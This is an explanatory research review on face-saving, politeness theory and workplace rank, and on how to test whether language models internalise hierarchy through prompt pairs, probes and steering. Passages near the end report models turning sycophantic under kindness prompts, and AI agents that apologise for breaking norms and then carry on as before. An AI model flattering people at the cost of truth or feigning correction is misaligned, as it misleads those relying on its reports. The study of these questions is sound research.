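# Face-saving and indirect disagreement as a test of whether language models internalise social hierarchy

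## Face, indirectness and rank in human workplaces

Face-saving is the effort people make to protect their own or someone else's public image from embarrassment. In a workplace, it shows most clearly when an employee disagrees with a superior. The employee softens the objection, phrases it as a question, waits for a private moment, or only hints at it. Sociologists and linguists have studied face-saving since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have put large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in the employee's position to test whether their wording reflects a grasp of who outranks whom. Judging the models' answers requires knowing how people behave in the same position, and how much an observer can infer from that behaviour about their grasp of rank.

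Suppose a team is halfway through a customer survey conducted by telephone, and the boss announces in a meeting that the rest will be done with an online form. One employee thinks the switch is a mistake. People answer differently on the phone and on a screen, so the two halves of the survey will not be comparable. The employee has to decide what to say.

### Face and the ways of threatening it

The sociologist Erving Goffman, who gave "face" its technical sense, defined it in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the part that others take him to be playing in an encounter. The boss in the meeting claims to be someone who knows how to run a survey. People lose face when something comes out that does not fit the image they are presenting, and they save face by keeping up the impression that it has not happened. They give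 face by helping another person come off better than he would have on his own. An employee who opens with "the online form would certainly be quicker" gives the boss some face.

Goffman thought that people show more consideration for the feelings of those with more power and prestige. He cited a cynical British civil servant, who said that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, but that those of a Permanent Secretary, the top official of a ministry, are "a principal element in the situation". Two people can still disagree openly without losing face if each portrays the other in a way the other would be willing to accept.

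He also noted that an observer can tell from face-saving which code a person follows, but not why he follows it. He may protect another's face out of attachment, or because he thinks the other has a moral right to it. Much of the resulting agreement is lip service. An observer cannot tell from an employee's nod whether the new plan has convinced him or he is frightened.

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned these ideas into a model of how speakers choose their words. They worked mainly from Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and British and American English, and argued that the same principles hold in any society. They divided face into positive face, the desire for others to like and approve of who one is and what one wants, and negative face, the desire to act without interference. A face-threatening act is an utterance that goes against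 either. The employee's objection threatens both, because it implies that the boss has made a mistake and presses the boss to give up a decision.

The model offers the speaker five options, in rising order of caution:

1. Speak baldly: "Don't switch to the online form."
2. Use positive politeness, which appeals to closeness or shared aims: "We both want numbers we can defend, so let's stay on the phone."
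3. Use negative politeness, which apologises for intruding and leaves a way out: "I'm sorry to raise this so late, but could we possibly finish by phone?"
4. Go off record: "We've already done half of the interviews by phone."
5. Say nothing.

With the first three, the speaker goes on record, and everyone can tell what he wants. When he goes off record, "the actor cannot be held to a particular intent", according to the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009). If the boss takes offence at the remark about the interviews, the employee can say he was only reporting progress.

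### Weighing a threat

How far down the list a speaker goes depends, on Brown and Levinson's account, on the weight of the threat:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, so it changes when the two swap roles. R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be. Brown and Levinson did not supply a measuring scale, so the one here is invented to show how the sum works. Each factor is scored from 1 to 5. A total of up to 4 leads to bald speech, 5 to 7 to positive politeness, 8 to 10 to negative politeness, 11 to 13 to a hint, and anything higher to silence.

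| Who proposes the switch, and where | D | P | R | W | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar colleague, in private | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Positive politeness |
| A familiar boss, in private | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Negative politeness |
| A colleague the employee hardly knows, in private | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Negative politeness |
| A familiar boss, in front of the client | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | Hint |
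| A new boss, in front of the client | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | Silence |

Only power differs between the familiar colleague and the familiar boss, so the three extra points are the effect of rank. But the boss and the near-stranger have the same total, so someone who overheard the apology and the "could we possibly" could not tell whether the employee was talking to a superior or to a person from another floor. Polite wording alone is therefore weak evidence that a speaker has noticed rank. To isolate the effect of rank, the comparison has to hold distance and imposition constant.

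The sum itself has had mixed support. Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested it on people with American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found that the size of the imposition had no statistically significant effect. If that is right, R matters less than the numbers above suggest. O'Driscoll (2007) makes a more basic objection in *What's in an FTA?*, which keeps the idea of a face-threatening act but denies that any act threatens face in itself. In a team that prizes open argument, "that won't compare" may be an ordinary contribution that doesn't threaten the boss's face. Sifianou and Tzanne (2021), in *Face, Facework and Face-Threatening Acts*, report that researchers have come to question whether face and politeness are so closely linked.

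### From command to hint

Some of the best evidence on rank and wording comes from airline cockpits, where a first officer sometimes has to correct a captain. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight short written incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asked them to write exactly what they would say. Captains and first officers read the same incidents with the roles reversed. The two versions were designed to differ in rank, but different people answered each one.

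Fischer and Orasanu sorted the requests into six classes, which Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* later made famous as degrees of "mitigated speech". Mitigation is the linguists' word for wording that softens a face-threatening act. Carried over to the survey, the six look like this:

| Class | What the employee might say |
|---|---|
| Command | "Keep the phone interviews." |
| Obligation statement | "I think we need to stay on the phone until the end." |
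| Suggestion | "Let's finish by phone and try the form next time." |
| Query | "How would you like to make the two halves comparable?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to hold off on the form." |
| Hint | "We've already done half of the interviews by phone." |

Captains mostly wrote commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly wrote hints, such as saying that a patch of weather on the radar "looks mean". Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, an earlier analysis with finer categories, reports that commands made up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers', while strong hints made up 11% of captains' requests and 27% of first officers'. The same split appeared when pilots proposed to do something themselves. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that captains simply announced the action 91% of the time, while first officers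 asked for the captain's agreement 57% of the time.

Higher risk made both captains and first officers more direct, but captains remained more direct. Captains used commands 47% of the time in low-risk incidents and 63% of the time in high-risk ones. First officers' use of obligation statements rose from 4% to 16%, but hints were still their most common approach.

These findings fit Brown and Levinson's theory, but the results on embarrassment fit it less well. The theory predicts more indirect corrections for more humiliating mistakes, and Fischer and Orasanu found no general shift of that kind. Captains used both more hints and more commands for such errors. First officers became more direct about a captain's big mistakes when the risk was low and more indirect when it was high. This is partly because a big mistake is both more embarrassing to hear about, which favours indirect wording,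 and more urgent to fix, which favours direct wording. The survey has the same problem, since a worse plan from the boss is a stronger reason to object plainly.

### What a missed hint costs

Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, studied crews' speech in transcripts from eight airline accidents. They coded each of 1,725 utterances as aggravated, direct, slightly mitigated or highly mitigated. Requests to superiors were more mitigated than requests to subordinates. The difference was statistically significant in the six transcripts they had set aside for testing (p = 0.009) but not in the two they had used to form their hypotheses (p = 0.32). The others were more likely to drop a new topic if the crew member raising it had softened it, and captains were less likely to adopt a softened suggestion.

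Every flight in the sample ended in an accident, so we can't tell from that result how often hints work on ordinary flights. People may also soften the suggestions they are least sure of, in which case the suggestions may fail because of the speaker's doubt, with the soft wording only a sign of it.

One of the eight accidents was the Air Florida crash of January 1982, in which a Boeing 737 took off from Washington in snow and crashed into the Potomac River. Fischer quotes part of the cockpit conversation. While the aircraft waited, 45 minutes after de-icing, the first officer pointed to the icicles, called de-icing "a losing battle", and suggested checking the wings again. The captain replied that they would be going in a minute. Fischer and her co-author Judith Orasanu describe two ways in which such indirect speech can fail. The listener may take the words literally and miss the request,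 as an office colleague might by answering "we've already done half of the interviews by phone" with "good, then we're on schedule". Or the listener may notice the request but mistake politeness for indecision and give it little weight.

The last part of the conversation is harder to explain by hinting. During the take-off run the first officer said outright that an engine reading was "not right". The captain said it was. The first officer objected again, then added "maybe it is". He had disagreed plainly, but withdrew the objection when his superior contradicted him. A person can soften an objection or withdraw it without doing both.

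Moderately direct requests may work better than blunt ones. Fischer and Orasanu asked another 63 pilots to rate how well each kind of request would work on them. Both ranks preferred the middle of the range, and even in high-risk incidents they rated "I think we need to" above a command. Requests with a reason scored higher than those without, though the pilots judged them equally direct. However, the question defined an effective request as one that also kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which tilts the ratings towards tact. Still, an employee who says "I think we need to stay on the phone, because otherwise the halves won't compare" makes a request and explains it without giving an order.

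### Position in place of strategy

In Brown and Levinson's model, a speaker judges how much a remark threatens someone's face and chooses how to soften it. In the late 1980s two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, objected that much of Japanese politeness does not work this way. A Japanese speaker has to choose among verb forms that mark the relation between the people talking, even in a sentence that threatens nobody's face. Matsumoto's example was "today is Saturday", which has a plain form, a polite one and a very formal one, none of them neutral. She also doubted that negative face, the desire to be left alone, could be basic in a society where people understand themselves through their place in a group.

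Ide called the alternative *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". Speakers recognise their social position and use the form that convention attaches to it. She contrasted this with "volition", the deliberate tact that Brown and Levinson describe, and held that languages have both in different proportions. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi frames the dispute as whether politeness is a strategic device or "social indexing", which marks people's social positions.

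The objection is strong against any theory that explains every polite form by a threat to face, but weaker against the account of how people disagree. An employee in Osaka can use the same faultless honorifics to tell the boss that the plan is wrong or to say only that the interviews are going well. The boss's position determines the verb endings in both cases, but the employee still chooses how much disagreement to put into words, and the honorifics do not reveal that choice.

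### Context, power distance and national averages

Researchers in this field often cite three theories that compare whole cultures. One is the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's distinction between high-context communication, in which people leave much of the meaning to the situation and shared knowledge, and low-context communication, in which they put most of it into words. In a high-context team, the remark about the interviews may be enough, because the boss is listening for it.

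The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede defined power distance as the extent to which the less powerful members of a group expect and accept unequal power. He derived national scores from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. Researchers now also give this type of questionnaire to language models. One of Hofstede's questions, which is very close to the survey case, asked how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers.

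Stella Ting-Toomey, a communication scholar, applied the idea of face to conflict in her face negotiation theory. She argues that everyone manages face during conflict, but that people in individualist societies attend more to their own face and tend to press their case, while people in collectivist societies attend more to the other person's face or to the relationship and tend to avoid the conflict or give way. The theory predicts that an employee in Seoul is more likely than one in Chicago to keep quiet in a meeting.

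Such predictions can be wrong even for groups. Surveys of pilots' attitudes had found little power distance between American captains and first officers and a steeper hierarchy in European crews. Fischer and Orasanu therefore expected European pilots' wording to differ more by rank. They repeated their study with 376 pilots from three European countries and found the opposite. European captains hinted more than American captains, European first officers gave more commands than American first officers, and the gap between the ranks was narrower. They suggest that the mismatch may be due to the methods. Agreeing that crew members should not question the captain is different from deciding how to word a question to a captain who is flying towards a storm.

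Using a national score to draw conclusions about one person is even riskier. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, and Hofstede warned that his scores describe societies, not individuals. A high national score for power distance does not show that a particular Korean engineer is afraid of her manager. That may depend much more on her years in the firm and her manager's temper.

### Indirectness inside and outside work

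The four studies in *Conversing Across Cultures* (Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, 2003) show how much a cultural difference can depend on the setting. The researchers expected Americans to be less alert to hints at work than elsewhere, because of an old Protestant norm that keeps personal feeling out of business, and expected no such drop among East Asians.

In the first study, 55 American, 59 Chinese and 47 South Korean business students read a short note reporting the results of an evaluation. The true scores were low, averaging 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 9. The note praised a few strengths, said that some other areas were poor but hard to evaluate, and ended "Good job!" Half of the students read it as a performance review and half as one friend telling another about a personality test. All of them had to guess the true scores.

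| Group | Average guess, work | Average guess, outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 6.24 | 5.86 |
| Chinese | 6.44 | 6.38 |
| South Koreans | 6.00 | 6.26 |

The Americans read the note more generously at work, as predicted, and the other groups showed no significant difference between settings. But the three nationalities did not differ reliably from one another, and the overall test for a different pattern across cultures was not significant (p = 0.14). The clearest result is that readers in all three countries mistook a bad evaluation for a fairly good one, which illustrates how much meaning can be lost when a message is softened. Because an American wrote the original note, this is a poor test of whether Koreans or Chinese read their own compatriots' hints better.

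The pattern was clearer in the next two studies, which used a questionnaire on which people rated how indirect they were with one particular person they knew either only from work or only from outside it. Among 219 undergraduates at an American university, the Americans averaged 2.94 for a work contact and 3.72 for someone outside work, on a seven-point scale where higher means more indirect. Students from East Asia averaged 3.74 and 3.61. So the East Asian students were more indirect than the Americans at work, but about as indirect outside it.

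Sanchez-Burks and colleagues also measured how collectivist each student was. Collectivism had a correlation of 0.13 with indirectness, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation between individuals. The difference between work and leisure remained after controlling for collectivism.

The participants in the last study were Thai employees of two American multinationals in Thailand. All said they were equally fluent in Thai and English, and each was randomly assigned a questionnaire in one of the two languages. Those who answered in English reported less indirectness at work than outside it, while those who answered in Thai reported the same amount in both settings. Changing the language shifted the answers of people from the same offices, which is hard to reconcile with the view that indirectness is a fixed national trait. The evidence is a little weaker than the random assignment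 suggests, because 83% of the Thai questionnaires were returned but only 54% of the English ones.

The three questionnaire studies rely on self-reports, and none of the four studies tests the Protestant explanation directly. They also leave out rank. The "specific person" from work could have been a boss, a colleague or an assistant, so the American average of 2.94 may combine different ways of speaking to managers and trainees.

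## What the test asks and what "internalise" could mean

With a language model, a researcher can isolate the effect of rank by changing "boss" to "trainee" in a prompt and running it again. The survey case suits this test. It adapts a scenario from *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), in which Japanese and American participants had to write an email objecting to their boss's plan. The recipient was always a supervisor of several years' standing, but a test of rank has to vary the recipient's rank. It should also let the employee choose when and where to speak.

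### Three instructions and three replies

The prompt puts the model in the employee's place and adds one of three instructions: "keep your relationship with your boss smooth" (harmony), "do not embarrass your boss in front of others" (public face), or "state your disagreement plainly" (directness). The replies below are invented, but a current chatbot could plausibly write any of them.

- Harmony, in the meeting: "The online form would certainly be quicker, and I'm happy to help set it up. At some point we might want to think about how the two halves fit together."
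- Public face, in an email an hour after the meeting: "Could we talk before the form goes out? People answer differently on the phone and on a screen, so I don't think the two halves will be comparable. I'd finish by phone."
- Directness, in the meeting: "I disagree with the switch. People answer differently on the phone and on a screen, so the two halves won't be comparable. We should finish by phone."

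| Instruction | Wording | Timing | Channel | Does the objection survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Praise, then a vague hint | At once | Public | Barely |
| Public face | Fairly plain, with a reason | An hour later | Private | Yes |
| Directness | Plain, with a reason | At once | Public | Yes |

Someone who scored only what the employee said in the meeting would count the public-face reply as silence, the most cautious of Brown and Levinson's options, but the boss still receives an objection almost as clear as the direct one. After the harmony reply, by contrast, the boss could say "good point, let's look at that later" and still send out the form.

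Soft wording does not have to weaken an objection this much. Sakai and colleagues used a draft that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a Japanese prompt. It thanks the boss for his hard work, apologises for the inconvenience and asks whether it "would be possible to reconsider", but it also warns that the final analysis may become less reliable. Counting hedges and apologies would distinguish this draft from GPT-5.5's blunter one, but both tell the boss what is wrong with the plan.

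The position therefore needs its own score, separate from the wording. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, similarly warn that in groups of AI agents that punish one another for breaking norms, an agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. They recommend measuring what agents do. In the survey case, that means checking whether the boss learns of the problem before the form goes out.

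A prompt for a single email also rules out some ways of saving face. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing AI assistants in East and Southeast Asia, lists careful timing and choosing the right intermediary among these. For example, the employee might ask a colleague the boss trusts to raise the matter. Any of these choices counts as a hierarchy-sensitive strategy if it changes when only the relative rank of the two people changes.

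### The inference in four steps

The case for saying that a model has internalised hierarchy runs as follows:

1. People's choice of how to disagree depends on rank.
2. The model's choice changes with the instruction or with rank.
3. The best explanation is that the model represents who outranks whom and uses this in choosing what to say.
4. So the model has internalised hierarchy.

The claim about people has good support, including from the cockpit studies. Researchers who test models often start from Brown and Levinson's theory, as *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) does. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English–Japanese translation, treats emails from subordinates to supervisors as writing in which people continually adjust their language to relative rank.

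But people of higher rank usually also have the right to decide. The employee needs permission to continue the phone interviews, so "could we finish by phone?" is accurate as well as polite. Some of what looks like care for a superior's face may only reflect who makes the decision. A researcher could separate rank from the right to decide by having the employee write to a senior manager from another department who has no say over the survey. If the softer wording disappears, the right to decide explains it better than rank does.

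### What obeying "preserve harmony" shows

The second step has a more serious weakness, because it covers two very different kinds of change. If a model becomes gentler after being instructed to preserve harmony, it has been told which strategy to use. It could comply by knowing what "harmony" means, without considering the boss's position, and might write the same gentle message to a trainee.

Models are good at this kind of matching. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models from four families chose which of four actions best fitted a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did worse when answering as a person who strongly held the value, with accuracy falling by up to 10% even on questions where they had already matched the value correctly. So a model can identify the action a value calls for and still fail to choose it when playing someone who holds that value.

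Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a similar dependence on explicit instructions when he varied status itself. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), then could revise their ratings after seeing each other's. In a pilot, Barkett gave the copies different credentials and expertise, and the lower-status copy moved towards its partner only 6 percentage points more often than the higher-status one (p = 0.23). In the main experiment, he called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior copy gave way in 59% of trials and the senior copy in 24%, a gap of 35 points.

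Barkett concludes that the models responded mainly to an instruction about whose opinion to weigh, and hardly at all to social cues. The large gap supports the first claim, since a prompt stating whose judgement takes precedence is an instruction to defer. The pilot is weak evidence for the second, because a statistically insignificant gap of 6 points is compatible with a small real effect.

The harmony instruction is still useful despite this objection. "Keep your relationship smooth" does not specify whether to hint, wait or send a private email, so a model has to fill in those details from what it learned in training. Anagnou and Salge recommend value-laden instructions for this reason. They distinguish stakes that the experimenter puts into the prompt, such as points for agreeing, from "emulated stakes", which are tendencies learned in training to act as though something mattered. An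 instruction that names a value without specifying the behaviour brings out emulated stakes, and a matched prompt with explicit points shows how much the experimenter's incentives add. To learn about rank, the researcher still has to keep the harmony instruction fixed and swap the boss for a trainee.

### Rival explanations for a difference

A model that disagrees more gently with a boss than with a trainee may be responding to the title rather than to rank. The word "boss" appears in many apologetic emails, and the model could be reproducing their style when the word appears in a prompt. One way to check is to replace the title with a description of the relationship, such as "she approves your holidays, and you have never approved hers". Another is to invent a firm in which "clerks" supervise "directors". A model that follows the titles will then soften its objections to the directors instead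 of the clerks.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on wording that minimises imposition, even where people prefer to build rapport. Without an email to a trainee for comparison, a hedged email to the boss may therefore show only how the model writes to everyone.

It can help to look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it reads a prompt. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature such as "the listener outranks the speaker" from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Showing that requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a pattern to the activations while the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes.

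Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a distinction that they could detect in a model's activations but could not use to control its behaviour. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one, and the study tested whether the small open model Gemma 3 4B tracks that difference. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they derived a pattern that separated open from settled outcomes, including on new prompts. When they used this pattern to steer the model, the median bet did not change, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. Similarly, a probe for rank could correctly identify the boss's seniority from activations that have no effect on the email.

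A failed attempt at steering is not conclusive either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. Steering with the pattern that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of success, while steering with an average of four other patterns scored up to 0.530. A researcher who had tried only the best separator could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information.

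### Playing a deferential employee

Even a model that represents rank and uses it may only be playing the employee its prompt describes, since a good actor in that role would also be careful with the boss. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a similar question about factual beliefs. A model playing Aristotle, for example, will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be various historical figures, it took on the identity in every check, but the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones moved little. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character also changed the signal little, and the model stood by the figure's false beliefs in only 14% of challenges. A more thorough method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised that to 62%.

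By analogy, telling a model to be a loyal junior employee may change what it writes without changing what it would otherwise treat as appropriate. The analogy is imperfect because deference is not a factual claim and a truth probe cannot measure it.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that holding a norm means taking part in a practice where others can challenge you and demand reasons, and that no fact about an isolated system can establish that it does so. On that view, no experiment on a single model could show that it holds a norm of deference. Anyone who accepts this argument should not use "internalise" to mean that a model holds a norm, but can still ask whether the model tracks rank.

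### Five meanings of "internalise"

Much of the dispute over the last step comes from the word "internalise", which can mean at least five things, each of which requires different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model has internalised hierarchy if it can follow an instruction about it. The test for this, which is close to a vocabulary test, is to compare the model's replies with and without the instruction, preferably using several wordings of the instruction.

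In a second sense, a model has internalised hierarchy if it responds to rank without being told to. To test this, the researcher removes every mention of harmony, face and deference from the prompt, states the two people's positions, and compares the model's replies to the boss with its replies to the trainee. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

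A more demanding sense requires the response to vary by degree. The model should be more careful with the head of the company than with a team leader, and should also consider how well the two people know each other and what is at stake. It should do so in unfamiliar cases, where it cannot copy a stock email. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer a useful way to test this. They gave models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and checked whether they affected indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. An equivalent test for rank would have the model decide whom to copy into an email, or in what order people should comment on a draft.

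In the fourth sense, the model has an internal representation of rank, and this representation causes the difference in its replies. Evidence for this has to include an intervention. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a positive result for values. Probes trained on abstract descriptions of ten values, including discipline and individualism, also detected those values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. Steering with the patterns the probes found changed the choices of six open models, but not how they interpreted the abstract descriptions. For rank, a researcher would also need to show that steering does not simply make all writing more formal.

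Finally, a model might hold deference as a value. It would then tend to give way to superiors even when doing so had drawbacks, think that others should do the same, and keep to this when someone argued against it. Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models hold false facts. Models given the facts in a persuasive prompt used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when another model argued back. Models trained on thousands of synthetic documents usually kept the beliefs, except where these contradicted basic knowledge. Deference that comes only from a prompt may be as easy to argue away as the prompted facts were.

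A model trained to please users could also appear to defer to superiors. Companies fine-tune chatbots on responses that people prefer, and Anagnou and Salge describe the result as an emulated stake in pleasing the user. Pleasing the user and respecting rank lead to the same answer if the user plays the boss, but to different answers if the user is the trainee and wants to know whether the boss's plan is sound.

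A model could meet a later one of these meanings without meeting all the earlier ones. For example, it could have a causal representation of rank that is too crude to distinguish one superior from another. A model could also adjust its tone finely to rank without valuing deference.

### Varying situation, relationship and culture

Telling these meanings apart requires varying one part of the scene at a time. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a framework in which the appropriate style of a reply depends on the situation, the relationship between the speakers, and their culture. With four professors who study culture and communication, they chose six situations, each with its own scale of style. The scale for critical feedback, for example, runs from polite to rude. They combined these situations with eight relationships, such as boss and employee,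 neighbours, or parent and child.

That gives 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that carry the same message in different styles. In one, an employee asks what the boss thinks of a slide deck, and the boss's possible replies range from suggesting that it "might benefit from" less text to ordering the employee to revise it "right away". The survey case needs the employee to criticise the boss instead.

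Three people from each of eight countries picked the reply they considered most appropriate. Instead of a single correct answer, Havaldar and colleagues calculated an accepted range for each country:

accepted range = μ ± 0.674σ

Here μ is the average of the three choices and σ is their standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, the range would cover the middle half of them. Suppose three Japanese annotators choose replies 1, 2 and 4. After rounding, the accepted range is 1 to 3, so a model that agrees with the third annotator is marked wrong. With only three annotators, one unusual choice can move the range considerably.

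Five models then chose replies for each country. On average, their choices fell within the accepted range 64% of the time for the United States and 49% for India, a difference of about seven conversations out of 48. A random guess would succeed 60% of the time if the range covered three of the five replies, so the percentages depend heavily on the width of the ranges. They also measure which reply a model selects as suitable when the prompt names a country, not how it would behave without that information.

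The framework is more useful for designing tests than for its scores. It keeps relationship separate from nationality, and the annotators' choices suggest that this matters, because in India gratitude was more common at work than in the family. But each pairing of situation and relationship has its own scenario, so the boss–employee and coworker conversations can differ in topic as well as rank. To isolate rank, a researcher would have to keep the scenario the same and change only the relationship.

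### A grid of minimal pairs

A minimal pair does this with two prompts that are identical except for one feature. In the base version, the boss proposes the online form in front of the team and the model plays the employee. Four changes give four pairs:

- Rank reversed: the model plays the boss, and a trainee proposes the form.
- Audience removed: the same two people talk alone.
- Stakes raised: the client will use the survey to decide whether to close a factory.
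- Country label changed: the office is in Japan instead of the United States.

The table shows what each meaning of "internalise" predicts. Only the prompt pairs in the first row include a harmony instruction, which appears in both prompts of each pair.

| If the model... | Rank reversed | Audience removed | Stakes raised | Country label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only follows the instruction | Equally soft | Equally soft | Equally soft | Equally soft |
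| reacts to rank unprompted | Plainer | No set prediction | No set prediction | Still softer to the boss than to the trainee |
| responds by degree | Plainer, especially across a wide gap in rank | Plainer | Plainer to both, but still softer to the boss | Some shift possible, but rank still matters |
| has a representation of rank that causes its replies | Internal signal flips, and flipping it by steering has the same effect | Signal for rank stays the same | Signal for rank stays the same | Signal for rank stays the same |
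| holds deference as a value | Expects the trainee to give way | Still gives way | Gives way at some cost to the survey | Gives way in either country |

So that the ranks can be swapped, the base prompt should say that the boss "proposes" the form, because trainees rarely announce decisions. If the researcher uses the public-face instruction, it should tell the model to protect "the other person", since an instruction to protect the boss would make the model protect itself after the swap.

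Each model also has to be tested in both ranks. In part of his experiment, Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. When the newer model was senior, the older one gave way 41 percentage points more often than the newer one. With the ranks reversed, the difference almost vanished, and he concluded that capability had overridden status. The results for each model on its own suggest instead that only GPT-4.1-nano reacted to its rank. It gave way in 37% of trials as the senior and 77% as the junior, while GPT-3.5-turbo hardly changed (74% and 78%). GPT-4.1-nano also gave way in 76% of trials when the two had equal status, so nearly all of its reaction came from the senior label. This would not show up in a grid with only a boss and a trainee, which is a good reason to add a colleague of equal rank.

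*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides a design for testing the effect of an audience. A prompt gave each model a preference for displaying either an apple or a banana in a room, and colleagues who favoured the other fruit. The model then voted, either anonymously or with its vote visible to the whole group. The researchers ran each version 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any existing preference for one of them. Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the vote was public. No colleague outranked the model, so an audience can change a model's answer even without a difference in rank. One model already conformed in every public vote, which left no room to measure whether further pressure had an effect.

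In the survey case, removing the audience means sending the other colleagues out while the boss stays. A model that is protecting the boss's public face can now speak plainly, but one that values deference still has a reason to be indirect, because the boss is present. A stricter version uses an off-the-record channel and tells the model that the boss will never see its reply.

"Stakes" can refer to the survey or to the employee's career, and the two may have opposite effects. Higher risk to the flight made the pilots in the cockpit studies more direct. Bito and colleagues raised the personal stakes by telling the models that the vote would count in a performance evaluation, and five of the six conformed more. A public vote had barely affected GPT-5.1, but the evaluation affected it strongly. A prompt with only the phrase "a lot depends on this" doesn't specify which kind of stakes is meant.

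The researcher should change the country label but keep the prompt language the same, because Sakai and colleagues found that models wrote more indirect and apologetic drafts from Japanese prompts than from English ones. Even then, a change in style may come from a few stock associations. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had one Gemini model write metaphors for different countries and told it to avoid clichés. For death in India, 17 of 20 answers used the same image of a breaking clay pot. A model might likewise write the same apologetic email whenever a prompt mentions Japan, which could be a sign of stereotyping. The researcher can check for this by reversing rank within each country. If the Japanese employee apologises as much to a trainee as to the boss, the model is responding to the country and not to rank.

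## How models word a disagreement with a superior

No published study seems to have compared the messages a model writes to a boss under the harmony, public-face and directness instructions. The few that come close either vary the instruction but leave out the boss, or include the boss but vary something else, such as the language of the prompt. Together they show fairly well what chatbots write when an employee has to object, but much less about why they write it.

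### Instructions to be kind or informative

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closest to varying the instruction. They gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The scene includes the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight replies (four descriptions and their negations). One prompt resembles the directness instruction and tells the model to be informative rather than make someone feel good. Another reverses the priority, which is a strong form of the harmony instruction, and a third asks for both.

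They then fitted the choices to a psychological theory of polite speech, in which a speaker gives each possible reply a utility:

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is high if the reply lets the listener work out the speaker's real opinion. U_soc is high if the reply implies a good opinion. U_pre is high if the reply conveys the blend of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. φ describes this blend, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The speaker weights each utility by its ω term and tends to choose replies with a high total. For a one-star cake, "terrible" is informative but unkind, while "not amazing" is tolerably informative and tolerably kind. People who wanted to be both informative and kind did use more indirect replies like this for bad cakes.

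Telling people to be informative instead of kind raised their φ only from 0.37 to 0.49. The same change shifted φ much more in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under the kindness prompt, the models put less weight on information, a pattern Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy, or pleasing someone at the expense of the truth. An instruction to maintain harmony might similarly lead a model to please the boss without telling them about a problem. However, the kindness prompt asked the model to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback", which is close to an order to withhold bad news. When the prompt asked for both, the models projected a more even blend. How much of an objection a model expresses under a harmony instruction may therefore depend on whether the instruction also asks it to be informative.

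*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, which used similar scenes, found that models sometimes kept to softer wording even when the goal was purely to inform someone about a poor performance. People often chose "was bad" in that case. When no goal was stated, GPT-4o's choices almost perfectly matched its choices under the informative goal (a rank correlation of 0.99), while those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were closest to its choices when it was given both goals (0.80). An instruction to be direct could therefore change one model's reply a good deal and another's hardly at all, because the second was already direct. To detect this, a test of the three instructions also needs a version with no instruction.

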